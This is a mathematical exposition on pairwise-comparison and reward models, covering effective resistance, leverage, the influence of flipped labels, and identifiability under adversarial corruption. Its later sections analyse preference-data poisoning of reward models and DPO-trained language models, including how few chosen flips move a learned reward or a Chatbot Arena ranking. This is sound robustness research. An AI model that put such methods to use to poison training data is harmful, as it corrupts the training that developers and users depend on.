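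Fixed features never raise the resistance between two items. This comes from a short derivation, not a published theorem. R_a is the largest ratio of the squared gap in a to the sum of squared gaps over all comparisons, among all sets of scores the model allows. Features only rule out some sets of scores, so they can't increase this maximum. The A–C resistance doesn't fall because its maximum occurs when B is halfway between A and C, which the salt model allows. Lower resistance means less random error, but not necessarily more accurate scores. If tasters care about something other than salt, the salt model's scores will be wrong despite their small random error, as they were in the journal model with country as its only feature.

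In a graph, the resistance between A and C is never more than the sum of the resistances from A to B and from B to C, but this rule fails for models with features. In the salt model, the resistance between A and C is 0.04, while the sum is 0.02. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are both the same weight θ times one gram, so their errors are identical and add up in full instead of partly cancelling. The rule still holds for the square roots of the resistances, since 0.2 equals 0.1 + 0.1. Extrapolating along a feature increases uncertainty faster than following a chain of comparisons, because a contrast k times as long as another has k² times its resistance, whereas a chain of k equal edges in a graph has at most k times the resistance of one edge.

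Leverage carries over without any such change. Drineas and Mahoney (2010), in *Effective Resistances, Statistical Leverage, and Applications to Linear Equation Solving*, prove that an edge's statistical leverage divided by its weight is its effective resistance. Statistical leverage is defined for any matrix, including the one whose rows are the difference vectors. The leverages are the diagonal entries of the projection onto that matrix's column span, and the leverage of a comparison z is zᵀ(NΣ)⁺z.

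The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, so the leverages add up to rank(Σ) instead of the n − 1 for a connected graph. In the soup example with separate scores, the three edges have leverages 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 2. With salt alone, the leverages are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1.

If each prompt–response pair in HH-RLHF has its own score, almost every comparison is an isolated edge with leverage 1. With 4,096 features instead, the leverages of all 160,000 comparisons add up to at most 4,096, so their average is at most 0.026.

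A comparison's leverage can be far above the average. It is 1 if the comparison's difference vector lies outside the span of all the others, which makes the comparison the counterpart of a bridge in a graph. Drineas and Mahoney report that leverages in real data are often extremely uneven. The standard method for computing leverages takes on the order of Nd² operations, or about 2.7 trillion for this example, which is a small job for a modern graphics processor.

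Rayleigh's monotonicity principle survives too. When NΣ is invertible, adding a comparison z lowers the resistance of a by

(aᵀ(NΣ)⁻¹z)² / (1 + zᵀ(NΣ)⁻¹z),

which is never negative. Ten more comparisons of A with C would raise NΣ in the salt model from 100 to 140 and cut every resistance by 29%. The principle applies to the sum NΣ and not to the average Σ, whose eigenvalues can fall when new comparisons are concentrated in a few directions.

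### Why the spectral gap depends on units

The natural replacement for the spectral gap is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, but it depends on the units of the features. Suppose annotators judge the tides comparison and the bread comparison 50 times each. The second feature records whether a response includes a worked example, and the number used to indicate that it does is arbitrary. The regularised resistance in the last column is aᵀ(NΣ + λI)⁻¹a with λ = 1.

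| Value for a worked example | Smallest eigenvalue of Σ | Leverage of each judgment | Resistance of adding a worked example | Regularised resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.040 |

The three versions describe the same data and, without regularisation, give the same fitted probabilities, but the smallest eigenvalue changes by a factor of about 200. In general, we can replace φ with Tφ, where T is any invertible matrix, and adjust the weights to compensate. NΣ then becomes T(NΣ)Tᵀ and a becomes Ta. T cancels in aᵀ(NΣ)⁻¹a, so that quantity stays the same, but the eigenvalues of NΣ can change.

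This problem doesn't arise in a graph, because one-hot coding fixes the unit for every item. With features, a spectral gap that doesn't depend on units requires a list of the contrasts that matter. The gap can then be defined as the smallest ratio, over all directions v, of the sum of (v·z)² over the comparisons to the sum of (v·a)² over the listed contrasts, because the units cancel in this ratio. This is a derivation from the definitions. For n items with all pairs on the list, it gives λ₂/n, so the ordinary spectral gap implicitly measures a graph against one in which every pair has been compared. A reward model has no equally obvious list, because the possible responses are practically unlimited.

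With regularisation, even resistance depends on the feature's units, as the last column shows. The low value of 0.008 comes from the penalty rather than better data. When the feature is only 0.1, a given effect needs a weight ten times as large. The penalty pulls large weights towards zero, which reduces the random error but increases the bias. For a direction v that the data give no information about, the regularised resistance is |v|²/λ, a finite value that comes entirely from the penalty. A moderate value therefore doesn't prove that any comparison gives information about v.

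### Weak directions without sparse cuts

A small spectral gap in a graph has a visible cause. For any cut, divide the number of comparisons that cross it by the number of items in the smaller group, and let h be the lowest value over all cuts. One form of Cheeger's inequality states that

h²/(2m) ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2h,

where m is the largest number of comparisons for any item. In the graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, h is 1/3 and m is 3, so λ₂ must lie between 0.02 and 0.67, and it is 0.44. If λ₂ is close to zero and m is moderate, some pair of groups has few comparisons between them, and an analyst can look for it.

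In a model with features, the data can leave a direction unconstrained even when the graph is well connected. Suppose six responses have the features (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (5, 5), where the first feature is length and the second is the number of citations, and annotators compare all fifteen pairs. The graph has no sparse cut, and its spectral gap is the largest possible for six items with one comparison per pair. But every difference vector is a multiple of (1, 1), so the data do not constrain the direction (1, −1). A new long response with no citations can therefore receive any reward relative to the six. The reverse happens in the tides and bread example, where the graph is in two pieces but the design covariance has full rank.

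The proof of Cheeger's inequality sorts the items by their values in the weak direction v and finds a sparse cut along that order. We can also sort responses by v·φ, but if v is weak because v·z is small in every comparison, there may be no sparse cut.

The easier half of the inequality still holds when a feature marks a group. If one feature is 1 for programs and 0 for prose, changing its weight affects only the comparisons between a program and a piece of prose. The number of such comparisons is that feature's diagonal entry in NΣ. So a sparse cut that the features can express still produces a weak direction, though weak directions can also arise without one.

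### The correspondences

Zhu and colleagues state the first row of this table. Butler and Whelan state the link to separability, and Drineas and Mahoney state the identity between leverage and resistance. The other rows are standard linear algebra or short derivations from the definitions.

| Listed items | Fixed features | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Laplacian L | NΣ | Nothing; one-hot features give L |
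| A chain of comparisons links i and j | a lies in the span of the difference vectors | The weights in the sum can be any numbers |
| Ford's condition | The data are not separable | A linear program replaces the search for chains |
| Effective resistance | aᵀ(NΣ)⁺a | The triangle rule holds only for square roots |
| Leverages add up to n − 1 | Leverages add up to rank(Σ) | Nothing |
| Bridge | Comparison outside the span of the others | Nothing |
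| More comparisons never raise resistance | The same | Nothing |
| Spectral gap | Smallest eigenvalue of Σ | Depends on the units of the features |
| A small gap implies a sparse cut | No general counterpart | The implication fails |

### Items with features and scores of their own

Like the lizard model, some ranking models combine features with a term for each item. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) studies the covariate-assisted ranking estimation (CARE) model, in which item i has features x_i and score α_i + x_i·β. The split between the two parts is ambiguous, because any change in β can be offset by changing the α_i. Fan and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the α_i to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with every feature.

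That requirement determines how the scores are divided but doesn't affect how well they fit. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) prove in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* that the CARE model reaches the same maximum likelihood as the plain Bradley–Terry model. Its fitted β equals the coefficients from an ordinary least-squares regression of the plain model's fitted scores on the features. Every fitted gap between two items is therefore the same in both models, and its uncertainty still depends on the graph, so adding fixed features to a model that already has item scores doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by a sparse cut.

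The theorem of Fan and colleagues also shows how much a stated error rate can depend on the features' units. They compare each pair of n items k times with probability p, and otherwise not at all, and they shrink the d features so that no x_i is longer than √((d+1)/n). The error in β is then at most of order √(log n/(pk)), while the largest error in any α_i is at most of order √((d+1) log n/(npk)), which is much smaller when n is large. They explain that the slower rate for β comes from the rescaling. The contribution x_i·β, which doesn't depend on units, has the faster rate. For score gaps, even the factor d + 1 seems to come from the proof, since the gaps are the same as in the plain model, whose error doesn't depend on d.

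Features that vary from one comparison to the next add information, such as home advantage or the order in which an annotator sees two responses. Dong and colleagues prove that the data identify all n item scores (up to a constant) and all d weights exactly when the matrix that places the item differences beside the feature differences has rank n + d − 1. For this, the graph must be connected, the feature differences must be linearly independent, and item scores must not be able to reproduce any combination of the features.

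An example with three teams illustrates the last requirement. If A hosts both of its matches and B plays C on neutral ground, home advantage is indistinguishable from A's strength in the data. If A hosts B, B hosts C and C hosts A, no set of team strengths can reproduce the home advantage, because home advantage, counted as +1 for the host in each match, adds up to 3 around the triangle, while differences in strength always add up to zero.

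Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, allow more features than comparisons, provided that only d₀ features matter. They penalise the absolute sizes of the feature weights, which sets most of the weights to zero, but leave the item scores unpenalised. For the model to be identified, the graph must be connected, and any 2d₀ features must remain linearly independent after removing the part that item scores can explain.

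Their error bounds separate the effect of the graph from that of the features. The bound for the item scores has a term D√(log n/h), where h is the sparsest-cut ratio and D is a generalised diameter of the graph, so bottlenecks still weaken the bound. The bound for the feature weights has a term √(d₀ log(n+d)/N), which doesn't involve the graph, and a term √d₀·nD/N, which is the extra error from estimating the item scores at the same time. Without item scores, the second term disappears, leaving the usual rate for sparse logistic regression.

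In simulations with 300 items and 1,000 features, the largest error in an item score barely changed as d₀ rose to 10, while the error in the weights grew roughly as √d₀. The theorem's proof of these rates assumes that the eigenvalues of the design covariance for the relevant features stay above a fixed positive constant. A linear reward model has no item scores, so it avoids the graph terms, but it would violate that assumption if its relevant features barely varied in some direction.

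## How far can a few flipped labels move a learned reward?

Reversing ten results on the bridge between the two triangles moved the fitted gap by 0.41. That shift was easy to calculate because no other comparison affects the gap. Most gaps depend on many comparisons, and the effect of a flip then depends on the curvature matrix H. The same formula applies to ranked items and to reward models with fixed features, but a limit that holds in every graph fails for features.

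### What one flip does to the fit

Let z be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let p = σ(θ·z) be the model's probability for the recorded result. The comparison adds −log p to the training loss, and the gradient of this term is −(1−p)z. After a flip, the term becomes −log(1−p), whose gradient is pz. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

pz + (1−p)z = z.

Because p cancels, the change is the same at every value of θ. In their paper on preference poisoning, Yang and colleagues prove this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), assuming that the language model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalising term. For DPO, the change is βz, where β is a constant in the loss. They derive the same identity, without β, for linear reward models. In a neural network, the change depends on the current parameters.

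At the fitted weights θ̂, the whole gradient is zero. A flip adds z to it, so the weights must move until the other terms cancel z. Close to θ̂, a small move Δ changes the gradient by HΔ, which gives Δ ≈ −H⁻¹z. The reward difference on a contrast a then changes by about

−aᵀH⁻¹z.

The quantity aᵀH⁻¹z is the comparison's influence on the contrast, and the minus sign means the reward moves against the recorded winner. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) gets the same result for rankings by treating a flip as two steps. Removing the original vote changes the contrast by −(1−p)aᵀH⁻¹z, and adding the opposite vote changes it by −p·aᵀH⁻¹z.

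The two steps imply that removing a comparison has nearly as much effect as flipping it when the model gave the recorded result a low probability. Removal has a tenth of the effect of a flip if that probability was 90%, and nine-tenths if the result was an upset with a probability of 10%.

Flipping a label changes neither z zᵀ nor p(1−p), so H at θ̂ stays the same. The formula is inexact only because the curvature changes as the weights move away from θ̂.

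### Ninety-six comparisons against four

Suppose a reward model has two features. In 96 comparisons the responses differ only in the first feature, so the feature difference z is (1, 0) up to sign. In the other four they differ only in the second, so z is (0, 1) up to sign. Annotators split evenly in both groups, so both fitted weights are zero.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 96 | 4 |
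| Curvature, at 1/4 per comparison | 24 | 1 |
| Standard error | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Shift from one flip, by the formula | 0.042 | 1.00 |
| Shift from one flip, exact | log(49/47) ≈ 0.042 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

One flip in the small group moves its weight 26 times as far as one flip in the large group, although the standard errors differ only by a factor of about five. When annotators have judged a contrast directly, so that a = z, the influence is aᵀH⁻¹a, which is the variance of the fitted gap, or its standard error squared. A direction with five times the standard error is therefore about 25 times as sensitive to such a flip.

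Two flips in the small group can turn its 2–2 record into 4–0. Without regularisation, the second weight then becomes infinite, whereas the formula gives a shift of 2. With a penalty of λ = 1, the first flip moves the weight by about 0.51 and both together move it by about 1.04. The penalty hardly affects the first weight, whose shift falls from 0.042 to 0.040. But the penalty can't distinguish false labels from true ones, so if four honest annotators had split 3–1, it would also reduce the fitted weight from 1.10 to 0.51.

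Now add a third feature that has the same value for both responses in every comparison. The data don't constrain its weight, so the penalty sets it to zero. Flipping labels can't move this weight, because the third entry of every z is zero. Adding one comparison with z = (0, 0, 1) would move it to about 0.40 with λ = 1, and to infinity with no penalty. A flip attack therefore needs directions that a few comparisons cover, and an attacker must add data to move the reward in a direction that no comparison covers.

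### Similar embeddings are a poor guide

Cosine similarity between a and z can be completely misleading about which labels are dangerous, because it ignores the H⁻¹ between them in the formula. A flip doesn't necessarily have its main effect on responses whose feature differences point the same way as z.

Suppose the earlier tides and bread comparisons each have 50 judgments, evenly split. The tides responses differ only in the citation, z = (1, 0), while the bread responses differ in both the citation and the worked example, z = (1, 1). Flipping one tides judgment that favoured the citation changes the tides record from 25–25 to 24–26.

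| Contrast | Cosine similarity to the flipped comparison | Change in reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Citation, (1, 0) | 1 | −0.08 |
| Citation and worked example, (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Worked example, (0, 1) | 0 | +0.08 |

The bread judgments still fix θ₁ + θ₂ at zero, so when θ₁ falls, θ₂ must rise by the same amount. The flip therefore changes the reward for worked examples, even though neither of the tides responses contained one. It has no effect on the contrast that looks fairly similar to the flipped comparison.

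Cosine similarity ranks comparisons correctly by influence only when H is a multiple of the identity and all the difference vectors have the same length. In general, the influence is the sum of (a·q)(z·q)/λ over the eigenvectors q of H, where λ is the eigenvalue for q. A flip can have a large effect when the contrast and the flipped comparison both have sizeable components along the same low-curvature direction.

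### Influence as a voltage drop

For listed items, the formula can be interpreted using an electrical circuit with conductances p(1−p). When one unit of current enters at item i and leaves at item j, the voltages are H⁺a, where a = e_i − e_j. The influence of a comparison between items k and l is therefore the voltage drop from k to l.

Suppose again that each edge of the two-triangle graph has 100 evenly split comparisons, and that the target is the gap between items 1 and 6, which are at opposite ends of the graph.

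| Flipped comparison | Share of the current | Shift in the gap between 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 0.027 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 0.013 |

The bridge is a weak point only for gaps between items in different triangles. If the target is the gap between items 1 and 2, which are in the same triangle, no current crosses the bridge, so flipping a label there doesn't change the gap.

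Voltages in a circuit are highest where the current enters and lowest where it leaves. This maximum principle, which Han and colleagues use in their proof, implies that no voltage drop exceeds the effective resistance of the target pair. Since the resistance computed from H is the variance of the gap, one flip anywhere in the graph can't, to first order, move a gap by more than the gap's variance. For the gap between items 1 and 6, that limit is 0.093, more than twice the largest shift in the table. If a gap has a standard error of 0.2, a single flip can't move it by much more than 0.04.

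Also, no edge can carry more than the one unit of current that enters the circuit, so the voltage drop across an edge with m evenly matched comparisons is at most 4/m. When two items are compared often, this limits the damage from any one of their records, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

### Why the limit fails for features

The maximum principle depends on difference vectors e_i − e_j. With one feature, such as salt, it fails when the comparisons span gaps of different sizes. Suppose tasters compare soups one gram of salt apart 100 times and soups five grams apart four times, splitting evenly in both cases. The curvature is 100/4 + 4 × 25/4 = 50, so the variance of a one-gram gap is 1/50 = 0.02.

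Flipping the label on a one-gram comparison moves this gap by 0.02, exactly the graph limit. Flipping the label on a five-gram comparison moves it by about 5/50 = 0.10 (the exact shift is 0.101), or five times the limit. The long comparison has more effect on the weight per gram, so a false label on it shifts every short contrast more.

With two or more features, the limit can fail even if all the vectors have the same length. Suppose two unit vectors are 60 degrees apart and the target is the unit vector halfway between them. If annotators have made four comparisons along one vector and 96 along the other, with the labels in each group evenly split, the variance of the target gap is about 0.35. One flip in the group of four moves the gap by 0.58.

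A weaker limit survives for any fixed features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|aᵀH⁻¹z| ≤ √(aᵀH⁻¹a · zᵀH⁻¹z),

so the influence is at most the geometric mean of the variance of the target contrast and that of the flipped one. The salt example reaches this limit, since √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.10. The limit also has a version in terms of leverage. If h is the leverage of an evenly matched comparison, computed with the curvature weights, a flip moves any contrast by at most 2√h of that contrast's standard errors. These limits are short derivations, not published theorems, and like the influence formula they hold to first order.

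An audit that checks only the precision of the target can therefore miss a reward model's vulnerability to flipped labels. It also needs to check for unusually long difference vectors and comparisons with high leverage.

### Noise adds up differently from chosen flips

Noise and attack act through the same influences but combine them in different ways. The variance of a fitted gap, aᵀH⁻¹a, equals the sum over all comparisons of

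p(1−p) · (influence)².

An attacker with K flips instead chooses which comparisons to flip. A flip helps the attacker only if the comparison's recorded winner moves the gap in the direction opposite to the one the attacker wants. To first order, the effects of flips add, so the largest possible shift is the sum of the K largest influences among these comparisons.

In a chain, the full unit of current passes through every link, so a comparison's influence depends only on how many comparisons its link has.

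| Chain | Standard error of the gap between the ends | Shift from one flip | Shift from ten flips on one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link, 100 comparisons | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.41 |
| 10 links, 100 comparisons each | 0.63 | 0.040 | 0.41 |
| 10 links, 1,000 comparisons each | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The gap across the middle chain has a much larger standard error than the gap across the single link, but one flip, or ten, moves it no further. The gap across the last chain has the same standard error as the single link's, yet a flip moves it a tenth as far. So the standard error of a gap doesn't determine how far a given number of flips can move it.

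The standard error of a reward gap limits how far K flipped labels can move it. When the comparisons are evenly matched, the squared influences of the labels add up to four times the gap's variance, so by Cauchy–Schwarz, K flips can move the gap by at most 2√K standard errors, to first order. They reach this limit only if all the influence is divided equally among those K comparisons. If it is spread over thousands of comparisons, a few flips move the gap much less.

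Doubling the dataset with the same mix of comparisons halves each label's influence on the learned reward but cuts the standard error only by a factor of √2. As the dataset grows, the effect of a fixed number of flips therefore becomes small relative to the standard error, but the effect of flipping a fixed share of labels does not.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, established the corresponding result for removals in a wide class of statistical estimates. They asked how much a conclusion could change if an analyst removed a small share of the data, chosen to change it the most. Trying every subset is impractical, since 400 data points have more than a billion subsets of four. They instead approximated the answer by adding up the largest influences of individual points, then checked it by refitting without those points.

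An estimate's sensitivity to a few data points doesn't vanish as the dataset grows, and standard errors don't reveal it. It depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in a single observation, which more data do not reduce. The sensitivity can be severe even when the model is correct and there are no gross outliers. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, one household among 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on profit.

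Random flips move the target far less than the same number of chosen flips, because most of them land on comparisons with little influence on it and their effects partly cancel. Their net effect is mainly to shrink all the weights. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that roughly 16% to 33% of the labels had to be randomly swapped to halve a neural reward model's average margin.

### How many flips a target requires

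Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses target weights θ† and wants training on the flipped data to produce them. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. Each flip adds a fixed vector to this gradient, so training ends at θ† only if the added vectors sum to −g†, making the total gradient zero. The attacker must therefore find a subset of the available vectors with that sum. Yang and colleagues show that deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

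A lower bound on the number of flips is much easier to derive. If no feature vector is longer than 1, then no difference vector is longer than 2, and one flip changes the DPO gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least |g†|/(2β) flips to reach the target exactly, or (|g†| − ε)/(2β) if a remaining gradient of length ε is acceptable.

In the example with 96 and 4 comparisons, every difference vector has length 1, and the same argument gives |g†| as the minimum number of flips for a reward model. Raising the second weight to log 3 takes at least one flip, since |g†| = 4 × (3/4 − 1/2) = 1. Raising the first weight to log 3 takes at least 24. Both bounds are exact here because flips within a group all change the gradient in the same direction. The gradient is a sum over the whole dataset, so if the mix of comparisons stays the same, the minimum grows in proportion to the number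 of comparisons.

When the vectors point in different directions, they partly cancel and the attacker needs more of them. Yang and colleagues measure this with the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two flip vectors. If B is the length of the longest one, K flips can't produce a sum longer than

B√(K + μK(K−1)).

If |g†| − ε exceeds this length, no set of K flips can bring the gradient at the target within ε of zero. Yang and colleagues call this an impossibility certificate. With ten flips, the longest possible sum is 3.2B if all the vectors are perpendicular and 10B if they are parallel.

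They also give a certificate that uses all the flip vectors together. K flips are too few if |g†| − ε is larger than √K times the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the flip vectors. It follows directly from the definitions that the square of this norm is β² times the largest eigenvalue of NΣ. So the design covariance, which flips cannot change, limits how far they can move the learned reward.

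The certificates have two weaknesses as a guarantee for reward models. They rule out one particular set of target weights, but an attacker who only wants to reverse the order of two responses can choose whichever weights do so with the fewest flipped labels. They also depend on the units of the features, as the smallest eigenvalue of Σ does, because they compare the Euclidean lengths of gradients.

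Yang and colleagues tested the role of geometry on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They used 20,000 training pairs and turned each response into 768 features with DistilBERT, a small language model with fixed parameters. From each set of 401 comparisons, they picked ten, added up the gradient changes that flipping their labels would cause, and checked whether a search given only the total could identify the ten.

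In a randomly chosen set, the coherence was 0.81, and the search made more and more wrong choices as it went on. In a set selected for diverse difference vectors, the coherence was 0.26, and the search consistently recovered more of the ten. They conclude that the geometry of the difference vectors determines how well an attack works.

That conclusion needs care because low coherence has two effects on the attack. Diverse vectors make it easier for the attacker to work out which flips produce a given total, but by the certificate they also limit how large a total K flips can produce. With ten flips and the measured coherences, the longest possible sums are about 5.8B for the diverse set and 9.1B for the random one. Similar vectors make the planted flips hard to identify mainly because other flips would produce nearly the same total.

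This reading also fits the retrained models, whose distance from the model trained with the planted flips changed only modestly even when the search found the wrong flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets. Failure to recover the planted flips is therefore weak evidence of safety. In another test, the search recovered all seven planted flips among 50 comparisons, and retraining moved the model's output probabilities away from the clean model's by about 19 times the typical distance between recovered and planted attacks. But those seven flips were 14% of the labels, and the attacker in all these tests knows the features exactly.

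### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

In the most striking result on real comparisons, removing two of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Using the method of Broderick and colleagues, they calculated each vote's influence on the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes with the most influence in the required direction, and refitted the scores.

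The removal swapped two versions of GPT-4, though the paper is inconsistent about which one led beforehand. In both removed votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna-13B and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Upsets like these matter most because, under the influence formula, removing a vote has an effect proportional to 1 − p.

In all their Chatbot Arena tests, every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. The voltage picture also explains this. If every pair of n items has the same number of evenly matched comparisons, the voltage drop across the target pair is proportional to 2/n, the drop between one of its members and any third item is proportional to 1/n, and all other drops are zero. In a reward model, comparisons on unrelated prompts can also affect the target, because they can share features with it.

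Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test on several of the same datasets and added flips. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the top-ranked item.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
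| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Men's tennis, top ten | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

On Vision Arena, MT-Bench and the tennis data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues used exactly half as many flips as removals, the ratio the formula gives for evenly matched pairs. On WebDev Arena they used 179 removals, but Huang and colleagues succeeded with 18 on the same data, so the larger count looks like an artefact of the search or of the treatment of ties. Each count is only an upper bound on the number of changes needed, since a better search might find fewer.

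A near-tie at the top is also a large part of why removing two votes was enough to replace the leader. When Huang and colleagues excluded all votes involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to replace the leader. When they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, so the cause isn't specific to judgments of chatbots.

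Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, so models with overlapping intervals can share a place. It took 29 removals to change which models ranked first under that system. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model has to overtake the other by more than the width of their confidence intervals. This took 13 times as many changes on average. A swap between two models that the data can't separate does little harm to a reader who looks at the intervals.

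Losing votes at random is much less likely to change which model ranks first than losing a worst-case set of votes. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the top model never changed.

MT-Bench was the most robust of the language-model rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions may be the reason. But it also has only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would make the ranking more robust too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

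For a linear reward model, the same audit takes little computation. An auditor solves one system of equations for H⁻¹a, then computes one dot product per comparison to get its influence on the contrast a. The auditor can then refit without the most influential comparisons or with their labels reversed. If the sign changes after refitting, that proves the preference is fragile. If the sign holds, the preference may still be fragile, because adding up separate influences can miss comparisons that matter only together. For example, when only two comparisons cover a direction, removing one may change little because the other still determines the weight in that direction, but removing both leaves no data on it.

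## How many false comparisons can be tolerated before the true scores are lost?

The influence calculations apply to maximum likelihood, which treats every label as genuine. A method that ignored suspicious comparisons might do better. But if an attacker corrupts enough comparisons, a false set of scores fits the data at least as well as the true set, and no method can identify the true set from the data alone.

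### Five items and one cut

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, give an example with five items and records for seven pairs. Each honest record is the exact probability that the first item in the pair beats the second. An attacker who wants to promote items 1 and 2 alters only the three records that link them to the other items.

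| Pair | True record | Record after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The true strengths (e raised to the score) of items 1 to 5 are in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21. After the attack, all seven records fit the ratio 14 : 28 : 8 : 8 : 12 exactly, so no check for internal consistency can detect the change. Item 1 has risen from last place to second.

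The attack works because it multiplies the odds in every altered record by the same factor, 3.5, which is equivalent to adding log 3.5, or about 1.25, to the scores of both promoted items. This leaves the gap between items 1 and 2 and the gaps among items 3, 4 and 5 unchanged, so the four records within the two groups don't need to be altered.

Altering two of the three records is enough for the attacker, because the false strengths then match six of the seven records, while the true strengths match only five.

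### An honest majority across every cut

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this kind of attack sets the limit for every graph. Their attacker knows the true scores and all the data, and can change, delete or add edges. The true scores are identifiable exactly when honest edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut.

To see why a majority is necessary, suppose that half the edges across some cut are corrupted by the same shift between the two groups, and the other half give the true gap. Swapping the roles of the two halves would produce the same data, so no method can tell which half is corrupted.

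A majority of correct comparisons across every cut is also sufficient to identify the true scores. For any other set of scores, we can group the items whose scores differ from the truth by the same amount. The two sets of scores agree on every comparison within a group, but a comparison between groups can fit only one of them. Most comparisons across the cut between one group and the rest fit the true scores, so the other set can fit only a minority of them.

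If the smallest cut in a graph has c edges, an attacker therefore needs to corrupt c/2 of them, rounded up. In the five-item example, items 2 and 5 each have only two edges, so one corrupted edge is enough to make either item's score ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness in GIF and YouTube, two real datasets used in earlier ranking research. Both contain cuts where corrupting a single edge removes the majority of uncorrupted edges.

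The theorem is about the number of corrupted edges rather than the number of false labels, so the bridge in the two-triangle graph counts as one edge whether it has one comparison or a hundred. An attacker who has to flip individual labels must flip more of them to corrupt a well-sampled edge.

Graphs without sparse cuts can tolerate much more corruption. Suppose each pair of n items has an edge with the same probability p, where p is at least a large constant times (log n)/n. Agarwal and colleagues show that the true scores are then identifiable, with high probability, if the attacker corrupts less than a quarter of each item's edges. An attacker who can corrupt more than a quarter can make the scores unidentifiable by splitting the items into two random halves, so that about half of each item's edges cross between them, and corrupting slightly more than half of those crossing edges.

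Limiting the corruption per item gives no such protection when only a few edges join two dense groups. Suppose each group has 100 items, with an edge between every pair in the same group and one edge from each item to the other group. The graph has 10,000 edges, and 100 of them cross between the groups. Corrupting 50 of the crossing edges makes the gap between the groups unidentifiable, although this affects only 0.5% of all edges and at most 1% of any item's edges.

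Identifiability doesn't guarantee that an efficient method can find the true scores. For random graphs, Agarwal and colleagues give an algorithm that deletes edges whose records conflict around a cycle. They prove that it works when the corrupted share of each item's edges is at most log(np)/(125 log n), a limit that never exceeds 0.8%. Their simulations suggest that it tolerates far more. For arbitrary graphs with an honest majority across every cut, they leave open whether any efficient algorithm exists.

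The limit is higher if the attacker controls voters instead of edges. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) assign voters to pairs at random, so malicious voters can't concentrate on one cut. Their method works on random graphs whenever honest voters are in the majority, and they prove that without an honest majority, no method works for all possible scores. But the guarantee requires a lot of data, such as 4,500 comparisons on every edge when 40% of voters are malicious and each item has at most ten opponents.

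### From cuts to hyperplanes

The cut-majority argument carries over to fixed features by a short derivation that is not a published theorem. Let θ be the true weights and θ + v a rival set of weights. The two predict the same probability for a comparison with difference vector z exactly when z·v = 0. Comparisons with z·v ≠ 0 therefore correspond to edges that cross the cut.

Suppose again that every honest comparison comes with its exact probability. Then the true weights are identifiable if and only if, for every nonzero v, honest comparisons with z·v ≠ 0 outnumber corrupted ones. If m is the largest number of difference vectors that lie in a single hyperplane through the origin, an attacker needs to corrupt (N − m)/2 comparisons, rounded up, to make the weights unidentifiable.

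When the difference vectors are in general position, any d of them are linearly independent, so a hyperplane contains at most d − 1 of them. Almost every comparison then crosses every "cut". In the HH-RLHF example, with 160,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, the attacker would need to corrupt 77,953 comparisons, nearly half.

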